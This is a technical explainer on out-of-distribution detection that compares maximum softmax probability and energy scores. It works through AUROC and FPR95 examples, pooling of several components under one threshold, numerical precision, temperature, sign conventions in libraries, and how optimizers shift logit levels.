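# Softmax and energy scores for out-of-distribution detection, and how to put several components under one threshold

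## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is judged

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into animal species or skin lesions into diagnoses. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that belong to none of those classes. Inputs of the kind the classifier learned from are in-distribution (ID), and the others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector often needs no extra model. It takes numbers the classifier has already computed, reduces them to a single score, and compares that score with a threshold.

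The classifier cannot do this job on its own, because it has no output for "none of these". Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the difficulty to the closed-set assumption, under which every test input comes from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption breaks easily. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that, in clinical practice, receives an image of a different skin condition or one with no lesion in it. The classifier will still return one of its diagnoses, and someone may act on it.

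### From logits to a score

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number per class. These numbers are the logits; they can be negative, and they have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For n classes with logits z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The softmax probabilities of the known classes add up to 1 for any input, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to no known class. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, T-shirts and trousers, and receives a picture of a sandal. If the logits are 1 and 0, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the logits are 3 and 0, the probabilities are 95% and 5%, so the classifier is highly confident in one class although the sandal belongs to neither.

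The Carpentries Incubator programming lesson *OOD detection* works through this case with a logistic regression, accepting a picture only if the larger class probability is at least 0.9. This rule still accepts nearly 200 sandals as shirts or trousers, and it rejects more than 800 actual shirts and trousers. Rejecting every sandal requires raising the threshold to 0.9999, which also rejects 52% of the shirts and trousers.

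The score in that rule, the largest softmax probability, is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Its use as a standard baseline goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), in which Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading its value as a confidence. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the MSP averaged 91%. Yet a random digit still scored higher than a random noise image about 90% of the time, so the order of the scores was informative even though their values were misleading. The main alternative to the MSP is the energy score, the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula, which Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed for this purpose in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020).

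### Near and far OOD inputs

Benchmarks usually take one whole dataset as ID and several others as OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022) separates near OOD inputs, which differ from the ID data only in what they show, from far OOD inputs, which also look obviously different. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts photographs of other objects as near OOD and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far OOD. A blurred photograph of a dog remains ID for a classifier with a dog class, because the right answer is still one of its classes.

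The division into near and far OOD datasets is less principled for ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes are so varied that closeness in meaning is hard to define. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, so it is unsurprising that the near group is harder.

### The threshold and the sign of the score

Here, a higher score always means that an input is more likely ID. The detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags those that score below it. Liu and colleagues use the same direction and set the threshold on ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of that data. This is sensible because nobody has a representative sample of everything that might turn up later.

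Other work uses the opposite convention. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, flag an input when its score is high, because their score measures how strange the input is. Multiplying a score by −1 converts it from one convention to the other. Forgetting to do so reverses the ranking of inputs, which makes a good detector an equally bad one.

### Twenty scores, worked through

Suppose a detector has scored ten ID and ten OOD inputs:

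- ID: 20, 19, 18, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 10, 8
- OOD: 16, 11, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1

If the threshold is 9.5, nine of the ten ID inputs score above it, so the ID acceptance rate, which papers call the true positive rate, is 90%. Two OOD inputs, with scores of 16 and 11, are also accepted.

Published comparisons mostly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. This is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better. With only ten ID inputs, the detector can't accept exactly 95%, so the threshold here has to accept all ten, and 7.5 does. At that threshold the detector also accepts the OOD inputs with scores of 16, 11 and 9, so FPR95 is 30%.

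AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the ID acceptance rate against the OOD acceptance rate as the threshold moves across the range of scores. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as one half, so we can compute it by counting pairs. The list contains 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD score of 16 is higher than six ID scores, 11 is higher than two, 9 is higher than one, and the other seven OOD scores are higher than none. Nine pairs are in the wrong order and 91 are in the right order, so AUROC is 91%. Random scores would give 50%.

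AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the MSP, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. ODIN also accepted 4.3% of the images from one OOD dataset, Tiny ImageNet, and 50.9% of those from another, the house-number dataset SVHN. Its AUROC on SVHN was still 89.9%. Recent methods still show such gaps between OOD datasets. With ImageNet as the ID data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 60.9% on the near OOD dataset NINCO and 18.2% on the far OOD dataset Textures.

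Whether near OOD data is harder to detect than far OOD data can depend on the ID dataset. With ImageNet as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues found that the plain MSP had an AUROC of 76.0% on near and 85.2% on far OOD data. With CIFAR-100, the order reversed, to 80.3% on near and 77.8% on far.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. A detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of them and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID inputs, so about seven in eight alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how disruptive a false alarm is.

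The name FPR95 is ambiguous because "positive" can mean ID or OOD. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers differ, so two FPR95 figures may measure different things. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines FPR95 as the rate of OOD inputs accepted as ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) still describes it as the rate of ID inputs flagged as OOD. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold for the twenty scores must flag at least 95% of OOD inputs, which here means all ten. That requires a threshold above 16, which also flags six ID inputs, so the same detector's FPR95 is 60% instead of 30%. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score does not change it, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

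### Rescaling the scores

Squaring all twenty scores changes their range from 1–20 to 1–400, but 91 of the 100 pairs are still in the right order, so AUROC is still 91%. Any strictly increasing transformation h leaves AUROC unchanged, because a > b exactly when h(a) > h(b). FPR95 also stays at 30% if the threshold is squared too, from 7.5 to 56.25. If the threshold stays at 7.5, eight of the ten OOD inputs are accepted as in-distribution.

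The word "strictly" matters because, as *proxymate* (2026) adds to its version of this proof, a transformation that maps different scores to the same value creates ties and may change AUROC. For example, a program that rounds probabilities to four decimals stores both 0.99996 and 0.99999 as 1.0000, which loses their order.

The situation is different when scores are transformed in different ways. Suppose the twenty scores came from two sources, A and B, which each handled half of the inputs, and someone then adds 20 to every score from B.

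| Source | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC within the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 18, 15, 13, 8 | 11, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 96% |
| B | 19, 17, 14, 12, 10 | 16, 9, 6, 4, 2 | 88% |
| B plus 20 | 39, 37, 34, 32, 30 | 36, 29, 26, 24, 22 | 88% |

Adding 20 to every score from B is a strictly increasing transformation, so it does not change AUROC within B. Of the 100 pairs, 50 compare two inputs from the same source, and 46 of those are in the right order both before and after the shift. The other 50 compare an input from A with an input from B, and 45 of those are in the right order before the shift. After the shift, every score from B exceeds every score from A, so the 25 of these pairs with an ID input from B are right and the 25 with an ID input from A are wrong. Overall AUROC drops from 91% to 71%, although AUROC within each source is unchanged.

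A single threshold also performs badly. It must stay below 8 to accept all ten ID inputs, but it then accepts all five OOD inputs from B and one from A, which doubles FPR95 to 60%. Raising the threshold doesn't fix this, because it must pass 22 to flag even one OOD input from B, and by then it flags every ID input from A.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct the extreme case. Their score has an AUROC of 100% inside every group, but its levels differ so much between groups that group membership decides nearly every comparison across them. With K groups of equal size, and as many positive as negative examples in each, the pooled AUROC is 1/2 + 1/(2K), which is 75% for two groups and 55% for ten. This is because a random pair of one positive and one negative example comes from the same group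 with probability 1/K and is then always in the right order, while a pair from different groups is in the right order only half the time.

Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) study forecasts that rank future periods by their chance of containing an event, and they decline to pool periods from different forecast windows. They point out that a pooled ranking can score well by separating windows with many events from windows with few, without correctly ordering the periods within any window. Detectors can have the same problem. If source B received mostly ID inputs and source A mostly OOD inputs, adding 20 to the scores from B would raise the pooled AUROC without improving detection within either source. Anyone who reports a pooled figure should therefore also report the figure for each source.

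Separate transformations can do harm, but the right ones can also undo it. *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) recalibrates the scores of different groups of classes separately, because a single monotonic transformation of all scores cannot improve AUROC.

### Components and how they share a threshold

A and B are components. A component is anything that supplies a score to the joint decision. It can be a whole model, one of several classifier heads on a shared network, an early exit (a small classifier partway through a network that lets easy inputs skip the remaining layers), or a different kind of detector. There are three ways to put components under one threshold.

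Each input may get its score from only one component, as in the table. In *MOOD*, Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) attach classifiers, called exits, at several depths of an image network. Simple images leave at an early exit and complex ones at a later exit. They found that the level of the energy scores differs between exits, so they adjust each exit's scores before comparing them all with a single threshold.

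In another arrangement, every component scores every input and the detector uses the highest score. ElAraby and colleagues do this with a network that learns groups of classes one after another. They compute an energy score for each group, recalibrate it and take the maximum, reasoning that an ID input should activate one group strongly and an OOD input none. Without correction, a component whose scores are all 20 points too high will supply the maximum for practically every input, and the other components will have almost no effect on the result.

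A formula can also combine several scores for the same input into one. CSI, a detector in the survey by Salehi and colleagues, multiplies the input's similarity to the nearest training example by the length of the vector with which the network represents the input. The formula determines whether a difference in offset or scale between the components does harm. In a sum, adding 20 to one component raises every total by 20 and leaves AUROC unchanged, but multiplying that component by 20 lets it dominate the total. In a product of positive scores, multiplying one component by 20 leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding 20 to it distorts the ranking.

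## Computing both scores from the same logits

The MSP and the energy score come from the same sum of exponentials, so a detector that computes one can get the other with almost no extra computation. A third score, the max logit, needs no exponentials. Below, K is the number of classes, m is the largest of the logits z₁, …, z_K, and log is the natural logarithm.

### The three formulas

- MSP = exp(m/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))
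- max logit = m
- energy score = T × log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

T is the temperature, a positive number that divides every logit before the exponential. It equals 1 until the part on temperature. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) justifies the max logit on the grounds that an OOD input does not strongly activate any known class.

Code that follows these formulas literally can fail, because exponentials grow quickly. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the largest logit whose exponential each number format can hold. It is about 88.7 for 32-bit numbers but only 11.0 for the 16-bit format fp16, and ordinary classifiers produce logits above 11. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest logit first. Let

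s = the sum of exp((zₖ − m)/T) over all classes except the top one.

None of these exponentials exceeds 1, so nothing overflows. Both scores then follow from m and s:

- MSP = 1 / (1 + s)
- energy score = m + T × log(1 + s)

s is the combined weight of the other classes relative to the top class. For the logits (8, 2, 1), s is exp(−6) + exp(−7) = 0.0034, which gives an MSP of 0.9966 and an energy score of 8.003. Blanchard and colleagues show that subtracting the maximum loses practically no accuracy. They advise against the common shortcut of computing the energy score first and then each probability as exp(zₖ − energy score), because it tends to produce larger errors.

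### How the two scores are related

At T = 1, the MSP is exp(m) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log MSP = m − energy score, or

energy score = max logit − log MSP.

The MSP is at most 1, so −log MSP is zero or positive, and the energy score is never below the max logit. If the max logit stays fixed and the other logits rise, s rises, which raises the energy score and lowers the MSP. Support for a second class therefore counts as doubt about the first under the MSP, but as further evidence that the input belongs to some known class under the energy score.

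The two scores can therefore rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Consider two inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Input | Logits | Max logit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.995 | 6.005 |
| B | 6, 5, 0 | 6 | 0.730 | 6.315 |

A is more likely to be ID according to MSP, but B is more likely according to the energy score. The max logit cannot separate them. MSP and the energy score disagree in this way whenever the input with the lower MSP has an equal or higher max logit.

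Which ranking is right depends on what B is. It could be an ordinary picture of a dog that looks somewhat like a cat. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, show such a picture from CIFAR-10, for which the network's dog and cat logits are close together. The MSP is lower for this picture because of the ambiguity between two known classes, although the picture is ID either way. But B could also be an OOD input that resembles two classes, in which case the energy score ranks it too high.

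In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two scores by how they treat the logits below the top one, which count positively toward the energy score and negatively toward the MSP. Neither score works best for every network. Of three ImageNet classifiers they compared, the MSP had the lowest FPR95 on one, the energy score on another and the max logit on the third.

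The max logit usually makes up most of the energy score. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this share on ImageNet classifiers. For a ResNet-50, it averaged 97.6% on ID inputs and 92.3% on OOD inputs. These percentages change if a constant is added to every logit. Adding 100 would bring both close to 100% without changing how the inputs rank.

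### Ranges and units

The MSP has a minimum of 1/K, when all K logits are equal, and approaches 1 as the gap between the top logit and the others grows. An MSP of 0.5 is therefore the minimum for a classifier with two classes but fairly high for one with 1,000, where the minimum is 0.001.

The energy score has no upper or lower limit, but Blanchard and colleagues note that with K classes and a max logit of m, it lies between m and m + log K. This interval is narrow, with a width of 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accordingly describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of the max logit.

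The energy score has the same units as the logits. If every logit rises by 1, so does the energy score. If the logits change by different amounts, the energy score changes by at most the largest of those changes. This bound, given in *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), is useful when someone compresses a network to make it run faster. If no logit changes by more than 0.1, neither does any energy score, and only inputs with scores within 0.1 of the threshold can cross it.

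### Shifting the logits, scaling them and adding classes

The following cases start from the logits (8, 2, 1) and from a single logit of 8 with all others at 0.

| Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.9966 | 8.003 |
| 3, −3, −4 (5 subtracted from each) | 0.9966 | 3.003 |
| 16, 4, 2 (each doubled) | 0.99999 | 16.00 |
| 8 and nine zeros (10 classes) | 0.997 | 8.00 |
| 8 and 999 zeros (1,000 classes) | 0.749 | 8.29 |

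Subtracting 5 from every logit lowers the energy score by exactly 5 but doesn't change the MSP, which depends only on the differences between logits. If one component produces the first row and another the second, they give identical probabilities for the three classes, yet an energy threshold of 5 accepts the input with one component and flags it with the other. The usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so such a shift doesn't change it.

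Within one component, a shift matters only if it varies between inputs, because it can then change the order of their scores. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, consider this a serious problem for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The detector they set out to improve mixes each node's energy score with those of its neighbors, so a single extreme score affects the nodes around it. They added two penalties during training, one on variation in the length of the logit vector and one on variation in the sum of the logits. On the citation dataset Cora, with OOD nodes made by altering the links, FPR95 fell from 73.2% to 25.6%. Since both penalties were active, this result does not isolate the effect of shifts.

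Fixing the length of the logit vector bounds the energy score, but not as tightly as Yang and colleagues state. For a vector of length M, they give the upper bound log K + M/√K. With 10 classes and a length of 10, this bound is 5.5. But a vector with one logit of 10 and nine of 0 also has length 10, and its energy score is 10.0004. M + log K is a safe upper bound because no logit can exceed M.

Doubling the logits roughly doubles the energy score and moves the MSP closer to 1. Kim and colleagues prove that when the max logit is positive, its share of the energy score never decreases as the logits are scaled up, and approaches 100%. A component with larger logits will therefore look more certain by either score, even if it is no better at telling ID inputs from OOD inputs.

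The number of classes affects the MSP more than the energy score. Each additional class with a logit of 0 adds a little to s. If the top logit is 8 and every other logit is 0, going from 10 classes to 1,000 lowers the MSP from 0.997 to 0.749 but raises the energy score by only 0.29. An MSP threshold of 0.9 would accept the input with 10 classes and flag the one with 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the top logit would have to rise to 12.7 to bring the MSP back to 0.997.

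Neither score is automatically comparable across components. The energy score is sensitive to the shift and scale of the logits, and the MSP is sensitive to their scale and the number of classes. The MSP always lies between 0 and 1, but two components can produce values in very different parts of that range.

### Saturation near 1

Liu and colleagues illustrate the case for the energy score by running a CIFAR-10 classifier on two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one OOD image of a house number from SVHN. Their MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

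By the identity, the SVHN image's max logit must be about 7.10, since −log 0.99 is 0.01. For the CIFAR-10 image, −log MSP is close to zero and the max logit is about 11.2. Almost all of the 4.08 gap between the energy scores therefore comes from the max logits, which the MSP discards. This shows that the MSP compresses differences at the top of its range. Both scores put the two images in the right order, so the example doesn't show that the energy score ranks inputs better.

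The compression is severe. With only one other class in contention, the MSP depends on the gap between the two logits:

| Gap | MSP |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 |

In exact arithmetic, these values stay distinct and in order, but a computer rounds them. When s is small enough, 1 + s rounds to 1 and the MSP becomes exactly 1. Based on the rounding units that Blanchard and colleagues list, this happens at a gap of about 7.6 in fp16, 16.6 in 32-bit numbers and 36.7 in 64-bit numbers. Beyond that gap, as *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) points out, further growth of the top logit is invisible in the softmax output, so all such inputs are tied at an MSP of 1.

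This happens often enough to distort published comparisons. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports how often rounding errors occurred for two kinds of image classifier, and how well the MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions on ID test images. For a vision transformer, a large and very confident type of network, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Precision | Rounding errors | AUROC, correct against incorrect |
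|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% |

The default is 32 bits, so a standard evaluation would have understated the MSP's AUROC by 9 percentage points. For a smaller convolutional network, only 1.5% of outputs had rounding errors at 32 bits, and the AUROC was the same as at 64 bits. These figures are for detecting wrong predictions, but ties between scores rounded to 1 can hurt OOD detection in the same way.

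The paper recommends converting the logits to 64-bit numbers, or dividing them by a temperature, before applying the softmax. Converting after the softmax cannot restore an order already lost to rounding. Dividing by a temperature, however, can change the ranking.

Another solution is to use log MSP as the score. The logarithm is strictly increasing, so log MSP ranks inputs exactly as the MSP would if it were not rounded, and computers can represent numbers close to 0 much more finely than numbers close to 1. For a gap of 20, log MSP is −0.000000002, which a 32-bit number can store. But with s this small, code that adds 1 and s before taking the logarithm returns 0, because the sum rounds to 1. Blanchard and colleagues use the function log1p, available in most numerical libraries, which computes log(1 + s) accurately for tiny s. Log MSP is then −log1p(s), which in 32-bit arithmetic distinguishes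 gaps up to about 87.

For plotting or setting thresholds by hand, −log s is more convenient. It equals log(MSP/(1 − MSP)), so it also preserves the order of the MSP, but its values don't crowd together at the high end as the MSP's do near 1. When only one other class has appreciable probability, it is close to the gap between the two logits.

### What a large temperature does

At any temperature, the identity becomes energy score = max logit − T × log MSP, with both scores computed at the same T. As T approaches 0, the energy score approaches the max logit. For large T, all the exponentials are close to 1, and a series expansion gives

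- MSP ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (m − mean logit)/T)
- energy score ≈ T × log K + mean logit

At a high temperature, the MSP therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average, and the energy score ranks them by the average itself. Adding a third input, C, to the earlier pair shows the effect:

| Input | Logits | MSP, T = 1 | MSP, T = 1,000 | Energy, T = 1 | Energy, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
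| A | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.33467 | 6.005 | 1,100.6 |
| B | 6, 5, 0 | 0.730 | 0.33411 | 6.315 | 1,102.3 |
| C | 6, 4, 4 | 0.787 | 0.33378 | 6.240 | 1,103.3 |

C has a higher MSP than B at T = 1 but a lower one at T = 1,000. Changing the temperature can therefore reorder the scores, which can change AUROC.

Raising the temperature often helps the MSP. Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, which combines a high temperature with small changes to the input image. When they varied the temperature alone, detection on CIFAR-10 improved up to a T of about 100 and then leveled off. They attribute this to the spread of the gaps between the top logit and the others. For a given average gap, ID images tend to have a larger spread. A dog image, for example, can have a high cat logit and a low truck logit. A larger spread lowers the MSP at moderate temperatures, which makes ID images harder to distinguish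 from OOD ones, but this effect vanishes as T grows. They chose T using 1,000 held-out OOD images per dataset, which someone building a detector may not have.

A high temperature usually makes the energy score worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 rose as T increased from 1 to 1,000, and they recommend leaving T at 1. Based on the expansion, this is probably because the score at high T depends mainly on the average of all the logits, which is a poor indicator of whether any one class fits. If a classifier's logits have the same average for every input, the score becomes nearly constant as T grows.

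*Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), however, uses a larger T for the energy score of a network whose training data included OOD inputs. That network's energy scores for OOD inputs crowded together at the low end, and the paper argues that a larger T widened the difference from ID inputs. The best temperature therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the score.

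Some models need a temperature well below 1. CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, compares them by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. According to *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), the similarity is typically around 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one. Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a similarity of 0.3 and the rest have 0.1. At T = 1, the MSP is 0.0012, barely above its minimum of 0.001. At T = 0.01, it is 0.999998. The paper's tests used a related softmax score, and detection was best at T = 0.01.

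The defaults in the Python library detectors reflect these differences, with T set to 1,000 for ODIN and 1 for the energy score. A component's temperature should not be changed casually, because the term T × log K also shifts the level of the energy score. At T = 1,000, this term is about 2,303 for 10 classes and 6,908 for 1,000 classes.

### Sign conventions

The original definition follows the physics convention that a stable state has low energy. Liu and colleagues define the free energy as −T × log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)), which is lower for ID inputs, and reverse its sign to obtain a score. Their version of the identity is log MSP = free energy + max logit. Later papers use "energy" for either quantity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a higher energy means that an input is more likely OOD. *Gradient Short-Circuit* defines energy without the minus sign, so a higher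 value indicates ID. *Class-wise Thresholding* puts a minus sign in front of all three scores, including the MSP.

Software is no more consistent, and its documentation can mislead:

- pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.energy* returns the free energy, so higher means OOD, but describes it as the "negative energy". In Liu and colleagues' usage, that phrase means the opposite quantity. The same library's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy* refers to the free energy simply as the energy.
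- pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.softmax* returns the MSP with a minus sign.
- TorchUncertainty's *EnergyCriterion* also returns the free energy, and its page uses both "energy" and "negative energy score" for it.
- detectors returns the energy score without a minus sign, so higher means ID.

For the logits (8, 2, 1), pytorch-ood thus returns −8.003 and detectors returns 8.003. With a single component, a sign error is easy to notice because AUROC falls well below 50%. It is harder to notice when several components share a threshold. If the detector takes the highest score, a component with the wrong sign will almost never supply it, and the detector will appear to work without that component.

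A quick test of each scoring function's sign is more reliable than the documentation. Under the convention that higher scores mean ID, the logits (8, 0, 0) must score higher than (1, 0, 0), whether the function computes the MSP (0.999 against 0.576), the max logit (8 against 1) or the energy score (8.001 against 1.551). If (8, 0, 0) scores lower, that component's scores must be multiplied by −1 before any other step.

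## What sets the absolute level of a component's scores

Two components can use the same formula and sign convention and still give the same images different energy scores, around 8 from one and around 20 from the other. Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This description has a sound mathematical origin, but ordinary training does not make it true. If the score did measure how common an input is in the training data, scores from different components might share a threshold without further work.

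### The energy score as a log density

A probability density p(x) is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare, and it integrates to 1 over all possible inputs. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read such a density off any classifier. They define the joint density of an input x and a class k as exp(zₖ)/Z. Summing over the classes and taking the logarithm gives

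log p(x) = energy score − log Z.

Z is the integral of exp(energy score) over every possible input, which for images means every combination of pixel values. Nobody can compute it in practice, but it is constant for a given model, so that model's energy score and log p(x) rank inputs identically. Each model, and each exit of a network, has its own Z, so scores of 8 and 20 from two models could correspond to the same density.

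Any classifier defines a density in this way, but it need not resemble the density of the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that training makes it do so. For a training input of class y, the usual loss is −log p_y, which equals

loss = energy score − z_y.

Training raises the true class's logit, z_y, and lowers the other logits. The true class normally has the largest logit, which dominates the energy score, so training should raise the energy scores of in-distribution (ID) inputs overall.

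This argument is incomplete. The energy score enters the loss with a plus sign, so whether the score rises depends on how much z_y rises relative to the fall in the other logits. The argument also covers only ID inputs. Raising a density in one place lowers it elsewhere because it integrates to 1, but the loss has no term for log Z, so nothing in the loss stops the scores of OOD inputs from rising too.

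### What the training loss leaves open

Adding the same amount to all of an input's logits does not change the training loss, and the amount can differ between inputs. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) write this amount as an arbitrary function c(x) in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, and point out that standard training does not optimize p(x).

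One choice of c(x) subtracts each input's energy score from its logits. The logits (8, 2, 1) become (−0.003, −6.003, −7.003), which are the logarithms of the three probabilities, and the energy score becomes 0 for every input. A network that ends in a log-softmax layer does this. It classifies as well as before, but its energy score is useless for OOD detection. Another choice of c(x) would make the energy score equal the true log density, and a third would reverse the score's ranking of inputs.

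The loss is the same for all of these choices, so the architecture, the initial weights and the optimizer, together with the loss, must determine the level of the energy score.

A classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each class doesn't have this freedom. It applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−zₖ)) to each logit, so a logit of 0 always means 50%, and adding 5 to every logit changes the loss. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compares the two designs on photographs of apple leaves in five disease classes. With pictures of cars as OOD data, AUROC was 48% for the MSP and 75% for the largest sigmoid output. Both the training and the score differed between the two designs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed level contributed.

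### Why the average logit stays put under some optimizers

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is pₖ − 1 for the true class and pₖ for every other class. These gradients add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

In most classifiers the last layer is linear, with zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. Here h is the feature vector from the rest of the network, and wₖ and bₖ are the weight vector and bias of class k. The gradient for wₖ is the gradient for the logit multiplied by h, so the gradients for the class vectors also add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of the class vectors at its initial value. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that this holds with or without momentum. They study language models, whose classes are vocabulary tokens, but the algebra applies to any linear last layer.

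The average logit of an input is the average class vector times h, plus the average bias. Independent random initial vectors largely cancel, so with K classes their average is about 1/√K times as long as a single vector, or 32% for 10 classes and 3% for 1,000.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes most of what is left. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that such a sum decays exponentially to zero, at a rate proportional to the weight decay. A more general theorem in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) allows the decay rate to vary during training. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum falls below 1% of its initial value after 100,000 steps of plain gradient descent.

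The average logit is then nearly the same for every input, and zero if the biases also average zero. This has a useful consequence. Each logit equals log pₖ plus the energy score, so averaging over the classes gives

energy score = average logit − (log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K.

If the average logit is zero, the energy score depends only on the softmax probabilities. It uses all of them, while the MSP uses only the largest, but it adds no information about the input's density beyond what they contain. Its minimum is log K, when all classes are equally likely. Because of this minimum, the normalizing constant Z would be infinite if inputs could take arbitrarily large values, and the score would not define a density. This problem doesn't arise for images because their pixel values are bounded.

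### Optimizers that let it drift

With Adam and its variant AdamW, the updates across classes need not sum to zero, because these optimizers divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first class is correct. The gradients for the three biases are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent changes the biases by 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 times the learning rate, which adds up to zero. Adam's first step changes them by 1, −1 and −1 times the learning rate, so their sum falls.

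In a language model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average of the token vectors was 82% as long as a typical token vector. With Coupled Adam, their variant of Adam that gives all the token vectors a common running estimate, it was 3%. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also attributes the common shift to Adam's running estimates.

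Any optimizer that rescales weights individually can cause such drift, but multiplying all gradients by one common factor, as gradient clipping by total length does, cannot. The running estimates in the language models were roughly proportional to token frequency, so an image classifier with equally common classes should drift less.

The drift can continue for as long as training does. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that the logits of language models trained with AdamW grew more with longer training and higher learning rates. In exact arithmetic, a drift in the average logit would not affect the predictions or the rest of training. But when logits are large, low-precision arithmetic rounds away the small differences between classes, and training can eventually fail.

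The remedies they compare also affect the energy score:

- Centering subtracts the average class vector from every class vector after each step, so the average logit is zero in a network without biases.
- Using gradient descent with momentum for the last layer alone preserves the zero sum.
- The z-loss adds the square of the energy score, multiplied by a small constant such as 0.0001, to the training loss. This pulls the scores of training inputs toward 0. The Z in its name is the softmax denominator, not the constant in the density formula.

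A component trained with the z-loss and one trained without it will therefore probably have scores at different levels, even if both classify equally well.

### When a training step raises the energy score

The gradient also shows when Liu and colleagues' argument holds. A small step of size η in the logits raises the true class's logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by ηpₖ. A small change in one logit changes the energy score by pₖ times as much. Adding up these effects gives

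change in energy score ≈ η × (p_y − (p₁² + … + p_K²)).

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.54, and the effect depends on which class is correct:

| Correct class | Its probability | Change in energy score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | +0.16η |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.34η |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.44η |

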